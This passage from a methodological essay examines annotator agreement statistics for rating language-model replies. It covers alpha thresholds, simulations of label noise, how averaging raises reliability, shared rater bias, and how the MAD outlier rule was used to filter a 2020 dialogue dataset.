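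Artstein and Poesio point out that the bands resemble conventions for correlation coefficients, where researchers generally consider values above 0.4 adequate. That threshold is low for a training label, because at an interval alpha of 0.4 most of the variation comes from people rating the same reply differently. "Substantial agreement" means only that the coefficient was between 0.6 and 0.8, so it is more useful to report the coefficient itself.

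### Reidsma and Carletta's simulation

Developers who train a model on ratings don't usually correlate two hand-coded variables, so Krippendorff's reason for 0.8 doesn't directly apply to them. Reidsma and Carletta tested whether 0.8 was still a good guide. They couldn't use real data to measure how much annotators' errors distort what a model learns, because nobody knows the correct labels. They therefore generated artificial data with known correct labels.

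Each dataset had 3,000 samples. Every sample had one feature with five possible values and one of five labels, each of which made up between 17 and 25 percent of the data. The classifier's job was to predict the label from the feature. In dialogue research, for instance, the feature might be a speaker's intonation and the label might be "question" or "statement". Reidsma and Carletta varied three things:

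- **The strength of the relationship** between feature and label, in eight steps. They measured it with Cramér's phi, which works somewhat like a correlation for categories, and it ranged from 0.06 (weak) to 0.45 (very strong).
- **The amount of coder error**, at 200 levels that gave kappas from 0 to 1. To calculate kappa, they simulated a second coder who made as many mistakes as the first.
- **The type of error.** Coders either made random mistakes or overused the rarest of the five labels.

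They trained a neural network on 2,000 samples with the coder's labels and tested it on the other 1,000. One test compared its predictions with the coder's labels, as researchers do in practice. The other compared them with the true labels, which are available only in a simulation.

Random errors did little harm because the network could learn despite them, even when kappa was very low. Its true accuracy was higher than its measured accuracy, because it sometimes gave the right answer where the coder had made a mistake. At a kappa of 0, the coder's labels contained no information and accuracy fell to 20 percent, the same as guessing.

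Overuse of one label had the opposite effect, making measured accuracy spuriously high when agreement was low. With a very strong relationship, this began when kappa fell to around 0.55. With moderate and strong relationships, it happened at kappa values that researchers commonly tolerate, and with a weak relationship it could happen above 0.8.

An example with invented numbers, in which each value of the feature favours a different label, explains both results. Of the samples with a given value, 40 percent have the favoured label and 15 percent have each of the other four. This gives a phi of 0.25, between the levels Reidsma and Carletta call moderate and strong. The best possible classifier always predicts the favoured label and is right 40 percent of the time.

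If each coder now replaces a random 30 percent of the labels with a random pick from the five, the favoured label drops from 40 to 34 percent and the others rise to 16.5 percent each. The favoured label is still the most common by far, so a classifier with enough examples learns the same rule as before.

If the coders instead replace that 30 percent with one particular label, E, then the favoured label drops to 28 percent and E rises to 40.5 percent. E becomes the most common label for every value of the feature, and the classifier learns to answer E every time:

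| | Random errors | Overuse of E |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa between two such coders | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy against the coders' labels | 34% | 44% |
| Accuracy against the true labels | 40% | 20% |

The coders who overuse E agree slightly more, and the classifier trained on their labels appears to perform better, but it is no better than guessing. The test doesn't reveal this because its labels contain the same excess of E.

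Fewer wrong labels are enough to hide a weak relationship. If 24 percent of the samples have the favoured label and 19 percent have each of the others, coders need to replace only 6 percent of the labels with E to make E the most common label everywhere. Two such coders would have a kappa of 0.89, above any of the usual standards. But the classifier would again answer E every time, and its measured accuracy would be 24.8 percent and its true accuracy 20 percent.

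### How well the simulation applies to ratings of replies

Reidsma and Carletta used unordered labels from one coder. The label for a reply is usually the mean of several ratings, but similar reasoning applies. If 30 percent of ratings are random clicks spread evenly over the scale, a reply that deserves a 5 gets 4.4 on average and a reply that deserves a 2 gets 2.3. The gap shrinks, but the better reply still has the higher label. By contrast, if annotators give extra points to long replies, the model learns to associate length with higher ratings. The annotators may even agree more because they share this bias.

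The claim that random errors are harmless needs more qualification. In Reidsma and Carletta's task, about 400 training samples shared each value of the feature, so the network could average out individual mistakes. They found that changing the size of the dataset made no marked difference, but their task was always this simple. Zhao and colleagues had 900 items, and no two conversations matched as closely as samples with the same feature value do, so their model had far fewer opportunities to average out errors.

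Beigman Klebanov and Beigman raise a related problem. Annotators mostly guess on hard items, and hard items probably resemble one another. For example, annotators might guess far more often on sarcastic replies than on plain ones. Even if each guess is random, the errors are then concentrated in one part of the data, where they can cause a model to misclassify easy items that look similar. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman prove that some learning methods recover as the dataset grows, but that the voted perceptron, which was popular at the time, can keep making these mistakes no matter how much data it has.

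Artstein and Poesio object to the simulation for a different reason. They accept that agreement coefficients predict machine-learning success poorly, but they think researchers measure reliability to find out whether the annotation captures something real. A model's success doesn't show this, because a model can learn a pattern that isn't worth learning. They regard acceptable agreement as a minimum requirement for believing that the labels mean anything. This is a good reason to investigate a low alpha, but it doesn't establish how much agreement is acceptable, and they admit that choosing a level is "little more than a black art".

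A later simulation supported the 0.8 standard. In *Establishing standards for human-annotated samples applied in supervised machine learning*, Oschatz, Sältzer and Stier (2023) simulated five coders who decided whether each of 1,000 documents contained a concept present in a fifth of them. They ran 63,000 simulations with three types of error: random mistakes, biases that differed between coders, and biases that all coders shared. They compared alpha with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged documents that contain the concept with the share of documents containing the concept that were flagged.

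Oschatz and colleagues concluded that an alpha of at least 0.8 is desirable for satisfactory predictions. However, they set no minimum F1 score for "satisfactory", so their results are better evidence for seeking higher agreement than for the specific threshold of 0.8. Shared biases lowered the F1 score at every level of alpha, which fits what Reidsma and Carletta found. Individual biases that cancelled out gave better F1 scores than random mistakes did at the same alpha. This doesn't fit well with Oschatz and colleagues' advice to always avoid both kinds of bias, and it suggests that a varied group of annotators is safer than a like-minded one.

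After both simulations, researchers still need to find out what kind of disagreement they have. Reidsma and Carletta propose setting aside every item on which two coders agreed and checking whether their labels on the remaining items are associated. If the disagreement is random, one coder's label should not help predict the other's. An association is a warning that the disagreement may be systematic, but failing to find one doesn't rule that out, because the sample may be too small. The check is difficult with crowd data because so few pairs of workers label enough of the same items.

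### Working back from a tolerable error

A team can decide how much error its purpose allows and calculate how much agreement that requires, instead of starting with 0.8. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman do this for test data. They assume annotators always agree on easy items and flip a coin on hard ones, and that a researcher keeps only the items on which all annotators agree.

In their example, two annotators make a yes-or-no judgment about each of 1,000 items and agree on 900, with both answers equally common, which gives a kappa of 0.8. If annotators guess at random on hard items, they agree on half of them, so the 100 disagreements imply about 200 hard items, 100 of which are among the 900 agreements. About 11 percent of the retained labels are therefore random guesses that happened to match, and the figure could plausibly be as high as 13.8 percent. If a researcher compared two equally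 good systems on those labels, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 35 correct answers, or 3.9 percent of the test.

To be 95 percent confident that no more than 5 percent of the retained labels are guesses, the researcher could tolerate only 33 disagreements, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.93. Five annotators guessing by coin flip would all agree only one time in sixteen, so unanimous labels are rarely the result of guessing. If the five agree on 660 items, those items meet the same 5 percent limit even though kappa is only about 0.64. The same tolerance therefore gives a threshold well above 0.8 in the first case and below 0.667 with five annotators.

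This model also helps correct a common misreading of alpha. ATLAS.ti says an alpha of 0.8 means that 80 percent of the data is coded better than chance, and compares an alpha of 0.5 to tossing a coin. Coders who tossed coins would have an alpha of about 0. The 80 percent figure is roughly right if every item is either perfectly clear or a pure guess, but ratings on a five-point scale seldom fit that pattern. For example, two annotators can differ by one point on every reply without guessing on any of them.

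Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, developed a more general method for setting a threshold for alpha. They needed people to time events in a video of someone moving rubber blocks. Three experts made 300 measurements each, and the team averaged these into a reference dataset. They then created 4,900 hypothetical evaluators by adding different combinations of constant bias and random error to the reference. For each evaluator, they calculated alpha against the reference and the percentage error of the measurements. They plotted error against alpha to find the worst error to expect at any level of alpha. They could then choose the largest error they would accept and read off the alpha it required.

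This threshold excluded one newly trained evaluator whose error was relatively high. The usual standard of 0.8 would have passed all the newly trained evaluators, since each had an alpha above 0.9.

The same approach could produce a threshold far below 0.8 for ratings of replies. Suppose a team will accept a variance of 0.25 (a standard deviation of half a point) among ratings of the same reply. The varied set of invented replies from the previous section has a total variance of 1.832, so the team would need an interval alpha of at least 1 − 0.25/1.832, or 0.86. The good set has a total variance of 0.175, which is already below 0.25, so the team would accept its ratings even if alpha were 0.

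The tolerance is hard to choose. Beckler and colleagues were measuring a physical quantity and could say how a timing error would affect their results, but a developer rarely knows how a half-point error in appropriateness labels would affect the finished model. The method also covers only the errors that someone thought to simulate. If all the experts who made the reference share a mistake, the method won't detect it.

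### Comparison with a replication

Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo proposed another alternative in *Cross-replication Reliability*. By James's summary, they argue that fixed thresholds are too rigid for complex or subjective tasks, and that researchers should use replications as benchmarks instead. A second group of annotators rates the same items, and the team compares the agreement within each group with the agreement between the groups. If a task is inherently subjective, agreement will be low in both groups, so low agreement in the original data doesn't indicate careless work.

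The SummEval ratings show how much information a second group of raters can add. The correlation between the experts' and the crowd's coherence ratings was 0.04. If both groups had been measuring the same quality with random errors, their reliabilities would imply a correlation of about √(0.79 × 0.83), or 0.81, by the formula at the start of this section.

A replication is expensive, and the result depends on who takes part. A second group from the same platform may agree with the first because it makes the same mistakes. If a different kind of group disagrees, the comparison doesn't show which group is right. But a replication does show whether different annotators would produce similar labels, which matters for training data.

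### Current guidance and the case for a fixed standard

Many researchers still report a coefficient with little context. James cites a 2024 analysis by Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych of 591 natural-language datasets. They found inconsistent quality control, and many papers reported kappa-type figures without accounting for imbalanced categories, sample size or the annotators' expertise. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff regretted that only about 69 percent of studies in his own field, content analysis, discussed reliability at all.

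In a 2026 guide, James describes agreement as an indicator that depends on context and doesn't endorse a universal cut-off. James recommends reporting confidence intervals, explaining the assignment of annotators and the handling of missing ratings, and checking whether particular categories or groups of annotators account for the disagreement. James also asks for evidence of validity, such as examples of ambiguous items or a comparison with an outside source. For subjective tasks, James suggests that preserving disagreement may be better than forcing a single answer, much as Kraus and Kroll argued in 2025.

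This advice is sound, but it gives researchers a lot of freedom. A team that has already paid for its ratings and obtained an alpha of 0.43 has an incentive to decide that its task is unusually subjective. Choosing a minimum in advance makes that harder to justify, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary. It also makes studies easier to compare. Beckler and colleagues reviewed seven recent clinical studies of agreement between evaluators. In four, it was unclear how the researchers had decided what counted as good agreement, and the other three each used different guidelines.

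A minimum also requires researchers to show more than better-than-chance agreement. Hayes and Krippendorff consider the comparison with chance irrelevant because even very poor data can pass it. They recommend testing whether alpha might be below the minimum, which requires a reasonable amount of data. In ATLAS.ti's example, two coders who use four categories equally often need at least 139 coded passages to test for an alpha of 0.8 at the 5 percent level, and 81 to test for 0.667.

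How strict the minimum is depends on the procedure used to reach it. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, warns that researchers get deceptively high agreement if they choose coders who know each other well, let them discuss how to interpret the instructions or settle doubtful cases by consensus. The choice of statistic can also affect whether ratings meet the standard. The newspaper ratings fell short of 0.8 on alpha but exceeded it on AC2. For the standard to be meaningful, a team therefore has to fix the coefficient, the difference function and the rules for excluding ratings before it sees the result. If it deletes disagreements until alpha passes 0.8, alpha no longer measures how well independent annotators reproduced one another's ratings.

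## Why crowd agreement is low and what averaging does about it

### Recent agreement figures

People who rate model outputs often agree far less than the 0.8 standard for alpha requires. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) asked 37 crowdsourced raters to look for human-like behaviour in chatbot messages, such as a claim to have emotions or a childhood. Three raters read each of 924 messages and answered yes or no for each behaviour. On whether the chatbot claimed agency, pairs of raters gave the same answer 71.68 percent of the time, but alpha was only 0.249. Across 13 behaviours, alpha ranged from 0.101 to 0.616.

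Raw agreement and alpha together imply how often two raters would have matched by chance:

| Behaviour | Raw agreement | Implied chance agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal history | 87.45% | 67.3% | 0.616 |
| Agency | 71.68% | 62.3% | 0.249 |
| Empathy | 55.57% | 50.0% | 0.111 |
| Explicit reference to a human-AI relationship | 95.57% | 95.1% | 0.101 |

Empathy and relationship references have almost the same alpha for different reasons. Only about 2.5 percent of the answers on relationship references can have been yes, so raters nearly always agreed by answering no. On empathy, yes and no were about equally common, and raters agreed little more often than if they had tossed coins. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that subjective tasks tend to have alphas in this range and that most of the behaviours were rare, which can lower alpha, though rarity can't explain the result for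 empathy.

Studies with rating scales report a similar spread. *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings of seven models' answers to questions about climate change. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a chatbot that explains policies to students, and *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) examined models' interpretations of what people had said. In *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder* (2025), experts scored analyses by three language models and by people. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated a model's summaries of legal reasoning, and in *Graph2Counsel* (2026), experts ranked artificial counselling sessions.

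| Study | Annotators | Scale | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulian and colleagues | Three per answer, after an admission test | 1 to 5 | Alpha 0.25 to 0.85, depending on the quality and the model |
| *Unjamming Deferrals* | Three | 0 to 2 | Ordinal alpha 0.687 for correctness, 0.894 for whether sources support the answer |
| *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* | Several | 1 to 5 | Intraclass correlation 0.492 to 0.545 for single ratings |
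| *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder* | Experts | Scores up to 5 | Alpha 0.55 to 0.84 |
| *From Judgments to Issues* | Two | 1 to 5 | AC2 at least 0.93 |
| *Graph2Counsel* | Experts | Ranks | Ordinal alpha about 0.70 for most qualities |

Many of these annotators were experts or had passed a test, so the figures are probably higher than an unscreened crowd would produce. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compared crowd workers with more attentive readers, its three authors, who were all doctoral students. The students, 165 crowd workers and 13 language models classified texts from 14 political science studies using the same instructions. The average alpha was 0.199 between a crowd worker and a student, and 0.329 between a language model and a student. In 11 of the 14 studies, the models agreed with the students more than the crowd workers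 did.

Both averages would probably be higher on an ordinary sample. The crowd workers saw only 20 texts per study, and half were the ones on which the language models had disagreed most. The comparison also used political texts, such as speeches and news articles, rather than model outputs, and nobody knows whether the students' answers were right. Still, crowd workers reproduced those answers less well than language models did.

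### Separating the causes

Low agreement may reveal an ambiguous task, several valid interpretations or inconsistent annotators, according to *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025). It may also occur because annotators use the scale differently, the instructions are unclear, or the items vary too little for alpha to be high. These causes need different remedies, and several can affect the same dataset.

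Crowd workers may disagree because they have less training than experts and less reason to concentrate, but careful people also disagree. On full random samples of 100 texts per study, the three doctoral students' alpha averaged about 0.45 and exceeded 0.8 in only one of the 14 studies. They had not practised together or discussed difficult cases, so a trained team would probably have done better. The crowd's alpha was lower, which suggests that inattention or inexperience added to the disagreement. Time spent on the task did not help identify careless workers. Those who took longer agreed slightly less with the students, if anything, although the relationship was weak.

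Carelessness doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because it would affect all the texts more or less evenly. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, crowd workers disagreed more on the texts that had also divided the language models or the students. The paper measured disagreement on each text by 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of workers who answered yes. This measure is 0 when everyone agrees and 0.5 when the workers split evenly. It averaged 0.242 on the texts that the models found clearest, roughly what one dissenter in seven would produce, and 0.379 on the texts that divided the models most, or about one dissenter in four. Something about these texts, or about how the instructions applied to them, made them hard for everyone.

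Some of the difficulty came from the instructions. For a study of whether officials were discussing an adversary's domestic politics, the researchers revised the codebook to include clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. The students' alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. This may exaggerate the benefit, since the students had developed the new rules themselves and had already read the texts once. Among crowd workers, who had neither advantage, alpha was 0.047 for ten using the old codebook and 0.355 for twelve others using the new one on the same 20 texts. The workers' agreement with the students rose only from 60 to 66 percent, which could easily have been chance in so small a test.

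Better instructions don't resolve every case. The students' alpha was lowest, at −0.022, for emotive rhetoric in parliament, where they had to decide whether routine thanks and praise counted as emotive. A rule either way would raise agreement, even if it didn't match what the researchers meant by emotive rhetoric.

Differences in how people use the scale are easier to detect when each annotator rates many items. Unofficial Google Data Science describes a model that splits the variance of ratings into differences between items, differences in annotators' overall severity, and noise. The post recommends rejecting a dataset if severity accounts for more of the variance than the items do. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses Rasch measurement theory, a family of models that places raters and items on one scale, to study severity in ratings of hateful comments. Each worker in the dialogue dataset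 gave too few ratings to estimate individual severity precisely, but estimating how much severity varies across the pool could still be useful.

The same kind of annotator agrees on some questions and not others, which severity alone would not explain. The human raters in *Rating the Raters* had an ordinal alpha of 0.810 for how respectful a comment was and 0.542 for the item on status. In the climate study by Bulian and colleagues, alpha for ChatGPT's answers was 0.85 for correct language and 0.31 for neutral tone. Two raters' scores differed by an average of 0.56 points for language and 1.30 for tone. When raters could mark an answer as biased, they made the same choice about ChatGPT's answers only 48 percent of the time. People with different views on climate policy may well hear bias in different places, so real differences of opinion are a plausible cause, although the ratings alone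 can't rule out that the question was vague.

The gaps between ratings also help to show when alpha is low because the items vary too little, as with the invented set of good replies earlier. In *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder*, alpha was lowest, at 0.55, for the analysis written by people, although about 86 percent of its scores were within a point of each other and most were 4s and 5s. For the climate answers, by contrast, the wide gaps between tone ratings show real disagreement.

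### Asking the same person twice

If a worker rates the same reply again some time later, any change must come from the worker and not from a difference between people. Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, propose reading this consistency together with the agreement between annotators:

| | Annotators repeat their own ratings | Annotators change their own ratings |
|---|---|---|
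| **Annotators agree with each other** | Straightforward task | Systematic errors, or values that have changed over time |
| **Annotators disagree with each other** | Differing perspectives | Ambiguous or difficult task, or poor work |

The most useful comparison is between the two cells in the bottom row, because a worker with a considered opinion should give the same rating next month, while one who clicked at random probably won't. But "differing perspectives" is too narrow a label for consistent disagreement, since a worker who is severe or has misread the instructions will also repeat their ratings. Inconsistent ratings can come from a careless worker or from a conscientious one who found the reply borderline. Comparing several workers on the same item helps separate these two cases, since many of them should change their ratings if the reply is borderline.

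Repeat ratings also show roughly how much each type of disagreement contributes. Suppose interval alpha is 0.43 between different workers and 0.85 between two ratings of the same reply by the same worker. About 43 percent of the variance then comes from differences between the replies, 15 percent from momentary fluctuation, and the remaining 42 percent from lasting differences between workers. If the second alpha is 0.50 instead, half of the variance is momentary and only 7 percent reflects lasting differences. Reducing distractions might raise agreement considerably in that case, but it would do little in the first, where workers mostly give similar ratings the second time.

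This calculation treats the second rating as a fresh judgment. A worker who remembers the first answer may repeat it, so the calculation can underestimate the momentary part. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which people became less consistent as the gap between ratings grew. The gaps ranged from minutes to days in one experiment and from one week to a month in the other. Longer gaps reduce the effect of memory but give people more time to change their minds. For their planned experiments on whether the matrix works, Abercrombie and colleagues chose a gap of two weeks and planned to ask other annotators whether each disputed item was ambiguous, difficult or subjective.

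Researchers rarely measure how consistently annotators repeat their own labels. Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 papers that reported this in a collection of more than 80,000 on language technology. More than half of the 56 concerned machine translation, and 15 didn't give enough information to determine how much time passed between the two ratings. Most of the others had people repeat items in the same session. The method is cheap enough for crowd work, since a team could show each worker two or three earlier replies again, but the test is convincing only if the worker comes back later to do it.

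### The reliability of a mean

Alpha measures the reliability of single ratings, but a model usually learns from the mean of several. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that researchers who use means but report only single-rater reliability are measuring the wrong thing and underreporting the quality of their data. They define k-rater reliability as the chance-corrected agreement between two sets of labels, where each label combines k ratings of an item.

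Wong and Paritosh tested the effect of averaging on WordSim-353, a benchmark of 353 word pairs. Thirteen people had originally rated how similar the words in each pair were, on a scale from 1 to 10, and later researchers used only the mean ratings. Wong and Paritosh repeated the rating task twice on Amazon Mechanical Turk, collecting 13 new ratings per pair each time. Alpha between the two replications was 0.574 when they drew one rating per pair from each, and 0.940 when they compared the means of all 13. The individual ratings fell well short of the usual standard, but the means, which serve as the benchmark's scores, were highly reproducible.

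Means agree better because individual errors partly cancel. The differences between items stay the same size when a team averages more ratings, while the variance of the error shrinks in proportion to their number. The reliability of the mean is therefore

reliability of the mean of k ratings = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the reliability of a single rating. This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. It lets a team predict the effect of extra ratings before paying for them. Wong and Paritosh estimated ρ from just two ratings per word pair, and the formula's predictions stayed close to the replication results all the way up to 13.

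The formula also fits the document grades in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*. Given the alpha of 0.571 for single grades, it predicts 0.80 for a panel of three, almost exactly the reported figure for panels that mostly had three members. This is a weak test because the reported figure is an intraclass correlation, which is closely related to the formula. A second, independent panel provides a stronger test, and its grades had a rank correlation of 0.773 with the first panel's.

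### Four ratings at an alpha of 0.431

In the dialogue dataset, ρ is 0.431 and each label is the mean of four ratings. The formula gives

4 × 0.431 / (1 + 3 × 0.431) = 1.724 / 2.293 = 0.752

so the original labels had a reliability of about 0.75 before Zhao and colleagues deleted anything. With five ratings per item the figure would be 0.79, and with six it would be 0.82. Six ratings for each of the 900 items would have meant buying 1,800 more, on top of the 3,600 they had, and none of the original ratings would have had to go. The 0.82 is not directly comparable with the alpha of 0.815 they reported after filtering, since that alpha is still a figure for single ratings.

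If a team analyses means of four ratings, the figure to compare with 0.8 is 0.752, because Krippendorff's remark about correlations applies to whatever numbers the researcher analyses. By the formula in the previous section, the correlation between perfectly measured length and these means would be 87 percent of its true value, compared with 66 percent for single ratings.

With four ratings per item, a single-rater reliability of 0.5 is enough for the mean to reach 0.8. When agreement is much lower, averaging requires many more raters. If Ibrahim and colleagues used the share of raters who answered yes as a score, they would need 13 raters per message to reach 0.8 for agency, and 33 for empathy. The formula behind these figures doesn't apply to majority votes. In such cases, Wong and Paritosh suggest comparing replications, or simulating them by resampling the existing ratings. Combining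 votes can still help. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, language models' alpha was on average 0.08 higher with the majority answer of the three students than with the individual students.

The number of ratings needed also depends on their use. Bulian and colleagues concluded that three raters per answer were too few to identify specific faults in an individual answer, but enough to compare models. A model comparison averages over hundreds of answers, whereas a training set needs a label for each one.

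One assumption in the worked example is that the published alpha is close to an intraclass correlation, for which the formula was designed. Interval alpha estimates the same quantity as the one-way intraclass correlation, and *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of ratings of student answers, found that the two generally aligned. An ordinal alpha could differ somewhat. If the right value for the dialogue dataset were 0.40 instead of 0.431, the reliability of the mean would be 0.73, and the team would need six ratings per item to reach 0.8. If it were 0.46, the reliability would be 0.77, and the team would need five. A small difference between coefficients therefore doesn't change the conclusion much.

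The formula also assumes that annotators' errors on the same item are independent. If workers discuss a reply, or paste it into the same chatbot and copy the answer, each additional rating from such workers adds less information than the formula predicts. A mistake that everyone makes is worse, because the agreement it creates looks like a real difference between replies.

### Errors that annotators share

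Suppose workers are supposed to rate appropriateness but all give extra points to long replies. Of the total variance, 30 percent comes from appropriateness, 13.1 percent from this shared preference for length, and 56.9 percent from individual errors. Length and appropriateness are unrelated. Alpha is again 0.431, because both of the first two parts make workers agree. The table compares this dataset with one that has the same alpha and no shared bias:

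| Ratings per reply | Reliability of the mean | Correlation with appropriateness, no shared bias | Correlation with appropriateness, shared length bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.83 |

Reliability is the same in both datasets, so it can't be used to detect the bias. Averaging helps even when the bias is present because it removes individual errors. But the correlation can't exceed 0.83, however many ratings are averaged. Adding ratings makes the labels a more precise measure of appropriateness mixed with length.

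Unofficial Google Data Science describes a case in which people labelled advertisements that might violate Google's policies. One group of ordinary workers used the existing labelling tools, another used new tools, and a group of experts served as the reference. The workers with the existing tools agreed with one another more than the experts did, but they appeared to flag too many advertisements. The workers with the new tools agreed less with one another, but once the analysts had corrected for unreliability, their combined labels were much closer to the experts'. More ratings from the first group would have made its labels even more reproducible without correcting the excess of flags. In a more extreme example, the two SummEval panels each have reliable mean ratings, but the two sets of means don't match.

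Averaging can also hide real differences of opinion. If workers are evenly split between a 1 and a 5, collecting more ratings makes the mean of 3 more reproducible, even though no worker gave a 3. The mean may still be acceptable if the developers want the average view of the workers on that platform.

Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both figures, because single-rater reliability describes the rating process and k-rater reliability describes the resulting labels. They leave open whether the usual cut-offs should apply to averaged ratings. A cut-off of 0.8 with no further conditions would be easy to meet by collecting more ratings. Even with a single-rater reliability of 0.05, the formula predicts that 76 ratings per item would reach it.

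## Deleting ratings that lie far from the median

Zhao and colleagues deleted disagreeing ratings from the dialogue dataset, which is cheaper than paying for more ratings. They used a rule that psychologists had recommended for finding outliers, or values unusually far from the rest. The rule compares each value's distance from the median with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median of those distances.

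### How the MAD rule works

Suppose nine people solve a puzzle, and a researcher records their times in seconds as 21, 22, 23, 24, 25, 26, 27, 28 and 290. The 290 is a typing error for 29. The rule finds it in four steps:

1. Take the median of the values, which is 25.
2. Take the distance of each value from the median, and then the median of those distances. In order, they are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 265, so the MAD is 2.
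3. Multiply the MAD by 1.4826, which gives 2.97.
4. Multiply the result by a chosen cut-off, such as 2.5, and delete every value further from the median than that. The limit here is 7.4 seconds, so the 290 goes and the other eight times stay.

The constant in the third step turns the MAD into an estimate of the standard deviation. Akinshin (2022), in *Finite-sample bias-correction factors for the median absolute deviation*, derives it from the normal distribution. Half of the values in a normal distribution lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median, so the MAD equals 0.6745 standard deviations. Dividing the MAD by 0.6745, or multiplying it by 1.4826, therefore gives the standard deviation. In a large and roughly normal sample, a cut-off of 2.5 means about 2.5 standard deviations.

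Many researchers use the standard deviation directly. Leys, Ley and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting outliers*, describe deleting values more than three standard deviations from the mean as common practice, but object that outliers strongly affect both the mean and the standard deviation. A blog post about their paper, *the mad method of outlier detection* (2017), compares this to a kitchen fire alarm that gets worse at detecting fires as more break out. In the puzzle example, the typing error raises the mean to 54 seconds and the standard deviation to 88.5. The upper limit is then about 320 seconds, so the 290 stays in.

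The median and the MAD would be the same if the researcher had typed 2,900 instead. Nearly half of the values in a sample can be wildly wrong before the MAD becomes useless, and Akinshin notes that no measure of spread can tolerate more.

The usual rule of deleting values more than three standard deviations from the mean can't delete anything from a sample of ten or fewer, because no value in a sample of n can lie more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean. For four ratings, that maximum is 1.5. If three workers give a reply a 5 and one gives it a 1, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, so the 1 is only 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. A team that wants to screen four ratings at a time needs another method, and the MAD is an understandable choice.

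Leys and colleagues recommend a cut-off of 2.5, according to the website Statistics By Jim. Researchers who want to delete fewer ratings can use 3, the default in Oracle's software documentation page *Median and Median Absolute Deviation Method (MAD)*. In a large, error-free normal sample, a cut-off of 3 would delete about 0.3 percent of the values, 2.5 would delete 1.2 percent, and 1 would delete 32 percent.

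### The 2020 dialogue dataset

Zhao and colleagues began with 100 conversations from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations written by people. For each one they assembled 20 possible replies: the original, a random reply from another conversation, and 18 produced by six language models with three methods of choosing words. They selected 900 of the 2,000 replies and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate how appropriate each was, from 1 to 5. The replies must have varied widely in quality, since some were written by people for that conversation and others came from a different one. Such variation tends to raise alpha, yet alpha was only 0.431.

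Zhao and colleagues classed this as "not good" and wrote that they therefore removed outliers to improve the agreement. Citing Leys and colleagues, they applied the MAD rule separately to each reply's four ratings, with a cut-off of 1.0. This marked 895 ratings as outliers, about a quarter of the total. The other 2,705 had an alpha of 0.815. Deleting the ratings that disagreed most was likely to raise alpha somewhat. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the data was reliable enough for their experiments.

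Their cut-off of 1.0 was far below the 2.5 that Leys and colleagues recommend. Losing a quarter of the values in a large sample would be a sign of serious trouble with a cut-off of 2.5, but a cut-off of 1.0 would delete about a third of a large normal sample even if every value were sound. The 895 deletions are therefore poor evidence that many workers were careless.

The paper leaves out three details that affect the figures: the difference function used for alpha, whether the MAD was multiplied by 1.4826, and what happened when the MAD was zero. Anyone reproducing the 895 deletions would need to get these details from the code and data that Zhao and colleagues released.

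Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues (2021) later reused the procedure for a competition of automatic evaluators, described in *Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems*. They followed Zhao and colleagues in collecting four ratings for each of 9,500 replies, and alpha was 0.688 after what they call "mean average deviation filtering". The phrase could be a slip for the median absolute deviation or the name of a different rule.

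Zhang and colleagues' overview of older datasets also shows how easily the deletions can go unreported. They list a companion set of 900 rated replies, based on the PersonaChat corpus, which Zhao and colleagues had collected by the same procedure. They give it 3,600 ratings and an alpha above 0.8 but don't mention outliers, so a reader would naturally assume that the alpha was calculated from all 3,600 ratings. For the DailyDialog set, they do note that the figure was calculated after outliers were removed.

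### What the rule does to four ratings

Four ratings are few enough to work out the rule's effects by hand. When the ratings are in order, the median lies midway between the two middle ones, and

MAD = ½ × (gap between the middle ratings + smaller of the two end gaps)

For a reply rated 2-3-4-5, the gaps between adjacent ratings are all one point, so the MAD is 1. The table shows the rule applied to six groups of ratings, using the constant 1.4826. The limit is the farthest a rating can be from the median without being an outlier.

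| Ratings | Median | MAD | Limit at cut-off 1.0 | Left at cut-off 1.0 | Left at cut-off 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-4-4-5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4-4-4 | 4-4-4 |
| 3-4-4-5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 4-4 | 3-4-4-5 |
| 2-3-4-5 | 3.5 | 1 | 1.48 | 3-4 | 2-3-4-5 |
| 1-3-4-4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 3-4-4 | 3-4-4 |
| 1-1-4-5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.22 | 1-1-4 | 1-1-4-5 |
| 1-1-5-5 | 3 | 2 | 2.97 | 1-1-5-5 | 1-1-5-5 |

At the cut-off that Zhao and colleagues used, the rule can delete ratings only one point from the median and keep a complete split. For a reply rated 3-4-4-5, it deletes the 3 and the 5, although the workers nearly agreed. It keeps all four ratings of a reply rated 1-1-5-5, because each is two points from the median, which makes two points the typical distance.

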